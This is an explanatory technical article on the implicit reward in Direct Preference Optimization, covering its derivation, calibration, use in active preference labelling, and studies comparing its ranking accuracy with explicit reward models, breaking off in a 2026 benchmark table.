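# The implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization: how reliable it is, and whether its confidence can guide preference labelling

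## What reward does DPO define, and what does it predict?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons. A labeller, either a person or another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the picked response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way to train models on human judgements. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores responses and then trains the language model to score well, whereas DPO needs no separate scoring model.

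DPO still defines a reward for each response. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the trained model gives the response divided by the probability the same model gave it before training. The rewards for two responses can be used to calculate the probability that a labeller will prefer one to the other. Anyone with both versions of the model can compute this probability before paying for a label, so researchers have asked whether it can help them choose which comparisons are worth paying to label.

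### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $\pi$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call $\pi$ the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

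A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response $y_w$ that the labeller chose and the response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected. Learning from such pairs requires some assumption about how choices come about, and the usual one goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the labeller picks the first of two responses with probability

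$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a probability of one half of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. Under this model, a labeller will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward, and will do so more often the closer the two rewards are.

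### The objective of RLHF

In the standard RLHF pipeline, developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on good demonstrations. They sample pairs of responses from it, collect labels and fit an explicit reward model, typically the same network with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number. Fitting means minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

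$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

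### From the objective to the DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, writing out the KL term turns the task into maximising the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

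The partition function $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

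As a recipe for building a policy, the formula is hard to use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out:

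$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and asks which parameters make the observed labels most probable. With $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio of a response, the DPO loss is

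$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is an ordinary classification loss, and its gradient puts the most weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. It has no KL term. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraint enters through the reference model instead. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that DPO and an explicit reward model can use the same pairs, loss and network. The two differ only in how they compute the reward from the network: an explicit reward model uses an added linear layer, while DPO uses the model's own log-probabilities.

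The DPO loss implies a reward for each response, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, called the implicit reward. The implicit margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Once the pair is labelled, the convention is to subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's. Preference certainty is the absolute value of the margin, which can be computed without a label. The implicit preference probability is the logistic function of the margin.

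### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +5 for response A and −8 for response B. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −0.8, the margin is 1.3, and the implicit preference probability for A is $\sigma(1.3)=0.79$. The pair adds 0.24 to the loss if the labeller picks A and 1.54 if the labeller picks B.

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small changes per token can produce a large log-ratio, especially in a long response. A log-ratio of +5 means that the policy gives response A about 148 times the probability that the reference model gives it. In a response of 200 tokens, raising the typical token's probability by 2.5% is enough to produce +5, and lowering it by 4% produces −8.

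Beta converts changes in the policy into preference odds. Training has multiplied the odds of the policy writing A rather than B by $e^{13}$, roughly 440,000. Raising that factor to the power of beta, here 0.1, gives preference odds of 3.7 to 1. With a beta of 0.5, the same two models would give a margin of 6.5 and a probability above 0.998, so the beta used in training is part of the definition of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. For a preference probability of 80%, the two log-ratios must differ by 13.9 at the first setting but only 2.8 at the second.

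The score is measured relative to the reference model. Without the reference, it would be the plain log-probability of the text, which tends to favour short responses and common phrasing regardless of what labellers think of them. When the original fine-tuned model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the chosen responses before running DPO. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under perturbed conditions, uses a cruder method to score DPO models without their reference, setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1 for every response. The score is then beta times the log-probability, and the derivation above no longer supports reading it as a reward.

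Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every implicit reward is zero, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes in passing. Every margin is therefore zero, every preference probability is one half, and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. This holds even for a pair in which one response is excellent and the other gibberish. The starting model may well be able to tell them apart when prompted to, but the implicit reward measures only how the policy's probabilities have changed since training began.

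### What the comparisons can and cannot identify

Adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change any comparison between those responses. Preference pairs therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, not the level of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues treat all reward functions that differ by such an $f(x)$ as one class, and show that all members of a class have the same optimal policy. They also prove that each class contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every response positive probability. DPO selects this reward, for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the construction to diffusion models, which are used mainly to generate images, and there too the reward has a prompt-dependent constant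 that comparisons cannot determine.

Implicit rewards of 0.5 for an answer about tax law and 0.2 for a poem do not show that the answer is better than the poem, but reward margins can be compared across prompts. Each margin is a log-odds, so under the Bradley-Terry model a margin of 2 means a probability of 0.88 that the higher-reward response is preferred, for any prompt. Pairs from different prompts can therefore be ranked by certainty.

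The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, each free to take any value. Real models do not meet this condition. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one response's probability also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the data. They construct a small example in which this goes wrong. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable parameter $\theta$, which gives them probabilities in the proportion $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. Training starts from $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses.

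The best fit to those comparisons is a margin of 1 between the first and third responses, which means $\beta\theta=1$. But raising the first response lowers the second by the same amount, so the margin of the first over the second is 2. That gives a preference probability of 0.88, when the true probability is 0.27. This error would occur even with unlimited, error-free data. A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, and the example doesn't show how often such reversals occur in practice. It does show that enough clean labels do not always make the implicit probability correct.

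### Accuracy and calibration

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. Only the sign of the margin matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10.

Calibration concerns the size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. For a preference pair, the confidence is the probability of whichever response has the higher implicit reward, $\sigma$ of the preference certainty, and it runs from 0.5 to 1. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and averages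 the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\Big|$$

An invented set of 200 pairs shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
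| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 200 | 0.81 | 141 | 0.705 | | **0.105** |

This model orders 70.5% of the pairs correctly and is overconfident, especially where its confidence is highest. The ECE is a coarse measure because it depends on where the bins begin and end, and because errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out.

Halving every margin does not change which response in a pair scores higher, so accuracy stays at 70.5%. Confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 fall to about 0.81, 0.63 and 0.52, much closer to the observed shares, and the ECE falls to roughly 0.02. A model's calibration can therefore improve fivefold with no change in its ability to rank. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that rescaling an image classifier's outputs by a single number likewise leaves its accuracy unchanged.

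Accuracy and calibration can even move in opposite directions. During part of one training run of a 110-layer image classifier, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse. The network was picking the right class more often, but its estimates of how likely it was to be right had become less accurate. The researchers' explanation is that a network which already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. DPO minimises a loss of the same kind, and its formula sets no upper limit on the margin.

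### Model uncertainty and label noise

An untrained DPO policy is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about what labellers want. It assigns a probability of one half to every pair, so every pair is a tie, its accuracy is one half, and its expected calibration error is zero. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a model has learned labellers' preferences, and a developer deciding where to spend money on labels also needs a measure of where the model lacks this information.

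DPO yields one policy and hence one margin per pair, and the margin alone cannot distinguish label noise from model uncertainty. Label noise is disagreement among labellers, or within one labeller on different occasions, that remains however much data is collected. More data would remove model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty. For example, two pairs might both have a preference probability of one half. People are evenly split over the two good answers in the first pair, so a thousand more labels would not change the probability. The second pair concerns a subject absent from the training data, and ten labels on similar pairs might move the probability to 0.9.

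Label noise is built into the Bradley-Terry model. If the true probability that the first response is preferred is 0.79, and 100 labellers judge the pair independently, the number who pick the first response follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 79. Gopalan and colleagues model repeated labels this way. Disagreement can be large in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues had volunteers compare summaries of Reddit posts, two people agreed on 65% of judgements if the summaries came from systems of similar quality, and on 87% if one system was clearly worse.

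How often labellers agree limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. If a share $p$ of labellers favours the first response and they judge independently, two of them agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. On the closer comparison this probability is 0.65, so $p$ is about 0.77, and no reward model could correctly predict a single labeller's choice more than about 77% of the time. For the lopsided comparison the limit is about 93%.

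AI judges also introduce noise. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models label the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same label both times for more than 90% of the pairs, but GPT-3.5 did so for only about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random labelling.

### Active learning

Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples to label next. In Muldrew and colleagues' version for DPO, each round starts with a random sample of prompts, and the latest policy writes pairs of responses to them. An acquisition rule scores every pair, the labeller judges the highest-scoring pairs, and DPO trains on all the labels collected so far. The rounds repeat until the labelling budget runs out. One of their acquisition rules scores pairs by preference certainty, the margin $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$,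 and selects those with the largest values. A rule that favours near-ties would select those with the smallest. Muldrew and colleagues do not claim that the margin captures model uncertainty, and they suggest modelling epistemic uncertainty explicitly in later work.

After the first round of 128 labels in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, choosing by certainty and choosing at random led to nearly the same win rates. A win rate here is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the trained model's responses won according to GPT-4. On film reviews, the win rates against the untrained model were 68% for certainty and 67% for random choice. On Reddit summaries, the win rates against summaries written by people were 52% and 51%. Muldrew and colleagues explain this by the fact that the initial model has not yet learned anything about the labeller's preferences. Under the formula, an untrained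 policy has a margin of zero on every pair, so all certainties in that round are zero and picking the 128 largest of several thousand is arbitrary. An acquisition rule that relies on the implicit margin alone therefore needs a first batch of labels chosen at random or by some other rule.

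## How accurately does the implicit reward rank new responses?

After DPO has trained on a first batch of labels, the margins are no longer zero, so the implicit reward can rank any two responses to a prompt. Most of the evidence on how often it ranks them correctly comes from comparisons with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. These comparisons are more informative than a single accuracy figure because the same label noise affects both models when they are tested on the same pairs.

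### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three instruction-tuned language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B (the numbers are parameters in billions), and trained each one both ways on three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people compared the responses of AI assistants. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compared responses from several language models. Each reward model ranked held-out pairs from its own training source and pairs from five other datasets, including summaries of Reddit posts and answers written with the help of a web browser.

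On held-out pairs from the training source, the implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of runs. The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three language models.

| Training data | Implicit, same source | Explicit, same source | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
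|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| All | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

Unfamiliar data reduced accuracy much more than the choice of reward model did. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit model. Lin and colleagues reported that, under such shifts, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

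A gap of 3 points would mean little in a single run. When Lin and colleagues varied beta, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for Gemma-7B, the implicit reward's accuracy on UltraFeedback ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. The result is convincing because the explicit model scored higher with every language model and every training set.

A new dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, both labelled by the same group of people. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The explicit reward model ranked responses more accurately than the implicit reward in both tests. The second test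 resembles active learning, where a reward learned from older pairs scores new responses.

There were exceptions, mostly when Chatbot Arena was the training data. Gemma-2B's implicit reward, trained on Arena, beat the explicit model by about a point on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another dataset labelled by GPT-4. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a public collection of chat, safety and reasoning tests, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on chat helped with RewardBench's chat questions, but this doesn't explain the implicit reward's lead of nearly 12 points on reasoning. When the training data was HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6.9 and 5.7 points respectively.

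When a reward model labels the training pairs, its ranking errors carry over into training. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several responses to each new prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of this on Gemma-2B with eight responses per prompt, once using the implicit reward to pick the pairs and once using an explicit reward model. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. The win rate was 10.09% before the first round. After two rounds, it was 13.86% with the explicit model and 11.13% with the implicit reward. The explicit model produced more than three times the improvement, though the experiment covered only one small policy model.

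### What one training step does to each reward

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in how training on one response changes the reward of another. A language model turns its input text into a vector, the hidden representation $h$, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model computes the reward as the inner product of a trained vector $u$ and the representation of the whole prompt and response, so that $r(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$. The implicit reward is instead computed from a language model's next-token probabilities. The model has a trained vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it gets these probabilities by computing the inner product of each vector with the representation of the text so far and converting the results into probabilities.

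Suppose training takes one small gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a labelled pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$. How does this step change the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to some other prompt $\bar x$? To get a readable answer, Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed and train only the vector $u$ or the token vectors. For the explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big)$$

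The factor $g$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome. The new response gains reward if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected response's. Its exact words affect this change in reward only through the representation.

For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{m}\rho_{k,m}(y_w)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{w,<m}}\big\rangle-\sum_{m}\rho_{k,m}(y_l)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y_{l,<m}}\big\rangle\Big]$$

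This sum compares every position in the new response with every position in the two training responses. Each comparison of representations has a weight $\rho$, which depends on the tokens at those positions. For a training response $v$,

$$\rho_{k,m}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_m]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<m})-\pi_\theta(v_m\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<m})$$

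The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token appearing in the other's place, and the last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of one half each at both positions, and the chosen training response has "yes". If the new response also has "yes", the weight is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, and with similar representations this term raises the new response's reward. If the new response has "sure", the weight is $-0.5$ and the term lowers the reward by the same amount. This happens because next-token probabilities must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely makes "sure" less likely, even though the two words mean the same thing here. Similarly, making "no" less likely in a rejected response can make "never" more likely. Training can therefore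 lower the reward of a response that means the same as a chosen one, or raise the reward of a response that means the same as a rejected one.

Razin and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a simplified case, in which the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50%, however long training lasts and however good the representations are. They again hold the representations fixed, and they assume that every training response is a single token and that the test pairs consist of tokens that never occurred as training responses. They also assume that both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly and are trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

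For example, training on "yes" over "no" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The model's raw scores for "certainly" and "never" don't change, and their probabilities are both multiplied by the same factor so that all the probabilities still add up to one. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, as they are for any two tokens that weren't in the training data. By contrast, the explicit model's vector $u$ converges to the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training representations by the widest margin, so the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

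These assumptions differ in important ways from ordinary training, where responses run to hundreds of tokens, most of which also occur in the training data, and the representations change too. Razin and colleagues also cite a more favourable result by Im and Li, who proved under similar conditions that the implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. New wording is the difficult case, and theory alone can't settle how much it reduces ranking accuracy in practice.

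### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of wording by training small explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen response to each prompt was one of four short expressions of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected response was one of four expressions of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, on the training prompts and on 40 test prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward not really". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly, on average over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

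An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and means that the implicit reward was almost always higher for disagreement. The wording may be part of the reason. Both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses, and DPO makes rejected responses less likely from the first token on. That would be a clear example of the reliance on tokens that Razin and colleagues describe, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme figure. The training data were also unusually repetitive, with only eight different responses.

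Their larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. To change the tokens of the test responses while keeping the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses and translate them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found 39 valid. To test a change of subject, they used two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. They trained a second set of reward models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, then used RewardBench's mathematics problems to test a change of wording, and chat and code to test a change of subject.

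The table gives accuracies in per cent, and margins relative to the spread of rewards in each test set. All figures are averages over the six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, implicit | Normalised margin, explicit | Normalised margin, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
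| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mathematics results fit the theory well. The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were equally accurate on RewardMATH. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit model ranked nearly every pair correctly, while the implicit reward did little better than guessing.

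Sensitivity to wording explains the chat results less well. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both models by about 6.5 points, from 75.2% to 68.7% for the explicit model and from 64.6% to 57.9% for the implicit reward. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. If sensitivity to wording explained the whole difference between them, new wording should have widened the gap. Razin and colleagues reply that the ordinary test set already involves new wording, since its responses are similar in meaning to the training responses but use different words. That could be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test on chat data.

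On new subjects, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit model or better. After training on chat, it was 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's mathematics problems (73.7% against 51.3%) and 8 points more accurate on code, while the two were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, it led by 14 points on code, but neither model did better than guessing on chat. The explicit model then led on RewardBench's mathematics problems, by more than the implicit reward had after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the implicit reward's advantage to later work. Lin and colleagues had found the explicit model ahead on most unfamiliar datasets, but those were largely other conversations and summaries, and they too found the implicit reward ahead on reasoning after training on Chatbot Arena.

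The two studies also disagree about data similar to their training data. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, Razin and colleagues found that the explicit model won every comparison and was 10.6 points ahead. Lin and colleagues found it less than 3 points ahead with either Gemma model, and found the two methods level when they used Mistral. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Razin and colleagues on 2,000. But the studies also used different settings and language models, and neither varied the number of pairs while holding the rest fixed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the implicit reward is weakest when labels are scarce, which is when a developer would most want to use it to choose new ones.

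Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap with Llama-3.1-8B. An explicit reward model uses only the representation at the end of the response, while the implicit reward also depends on representations of the incomplete response, which may be misleading. To test whether this mattered, they trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations. To test the role of the reference model, they tried an implicit reward without it. The gap remained in both cases.

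In a third type of reward model, the reward is the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. After training on RewardMATH, this model ranked 91.8% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, against 51.5% for the implicit reward. Since it also uses the language model's token probabilities, the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from scoring the tokens of the response itself, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

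### Margins relative to the spread of rewards

The size of a raw margin depends on beta and on how far training has moved the policy, so Razin and colleagues normalised the margins before comparing them. They divided each absolute margin by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards of all responses in the test set, and averaged the result:

$$\frac{|r(x,y)-r(x,y')|}{s}$$

If the rewards followed a normal distribution, two responses picked at random from the whole test set would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. A normalised margin below this suggests that the reward model separates two responses to the same prompt less than it separates two random responses. The implicit reward's normalised margins were smaller than the explicit model's in every row of the table. Small margins are a disadvantage in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns slowly when the responses it generates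 all receive nearly the same reward.

Larger margins did not always mean more accurate rankings. After training on chat, the explicit model had larger margins than the implicit one on new subjects (0.81 against 0.73) but was 10 points less accurate. The normalised margin also can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because the preference probability depends on the scale of the rewards, which dividing by the standard deviation removes.

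### Is generating harder than judging?

A rival explanation is that the implicit reward might do worse than an explicit reward model because it has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The same probabilities that score responses also generate them, so raising the reward of a correct answer makes the policy more likely to write it. For many tasks, producing a good answer is harder than recognising one, which is all an explicit reward model has to do.

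According to Razin and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues argued in 2025 that this difference between generating and judging explains why DPO usually produces worse policies than RLHF. The workshop paper *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to the reward itself. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit the data well.

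Razin and colleagues address this question with a proof and an experiment. The proof constructs a policy whose implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, even though the policy may rarely generate a correct response. The construction multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the factor is about 7.4, so if the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy would do so about seven times in a billion.

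A margin of 0.2 is small, however, and gives a preference probability of only 0.55. By the definition of the implicit reward, a margin of at least $\delta$ between every correct and every incorrect response multiplies the odds of writing a correct response by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With the same beta, a margin of 3, which gives a preference probability of 0.95, would multiply those odds by at least about ten trillion. Such a policy would nearly always write correct responses, unless they had been extraordinarily rare to begin with. A policy can therefore learn to rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones, but this is much harder if it must also be confident about every possible pair.

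For their experiment, Razin and colleagues chose Hamiltonian cycles, which are much harder to find than to check. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a route by following its links, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The researchers generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks of ten points each, and paired a valid route with an invalid one for every network. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters.

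On the test networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. Yet when the implicit reward's policy generated one route for every training and test network, none was valid. This is good evidence against the idea that an implicit reward must learn to generate valid responses before it can rank them. But this is a single artificial task, and using the same model to generate and rank responses might still reduce its ranking accuracy on open-ended writing.

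There is also some evidence against the claim about model size. In the tests on chat and mathematics, both kinds of reward model fitted more than 99% of their training pairs. Lin and colleagues used much larger training sets and also found that the two kinds fitted them about equally well. The implicit reward ranked new pairs less accurately, which a lack of capacity to fit the training data would not explain.

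The two groups disagree partly because they are trying to explain different things. Swamy and colleagues compared the policies that DPO and RLHF produce, while Razin and colleagues measured how accurately rewards rank responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may explain why one policy writes better answers than another. They argue only that it does not explain the difference in ranking accuracy.

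The workshop paper also attributes the problem to token probabilities, which brings its explanation closer to that of Razin and colleagues. It argues that the large vocabulary, with its many rare tokens, makes learning inefficient. It proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward. If we assume fixed representations, removing the softmax makes the weight $\rho$ equal to 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. Training on "yes" would then no longer lower the reward of "sure", though it would not raise it either. The score would also no longer be a log-ratio of probabilities, so the derivation that connects the DPO reward with the best policy would not apply.

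### Scores on a 2026 benchmark

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could match a response to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same question in different styles, and four prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In an item about what armed robbery is, a short, formal definition suits a prompt about preparing legal documents, and a long, casual explanation suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% at picking the best of the four responses. The table shows the two DPO models in the test, with four others for comparison.

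| Model | Source of the reward | Pairs (%) | Best of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 |
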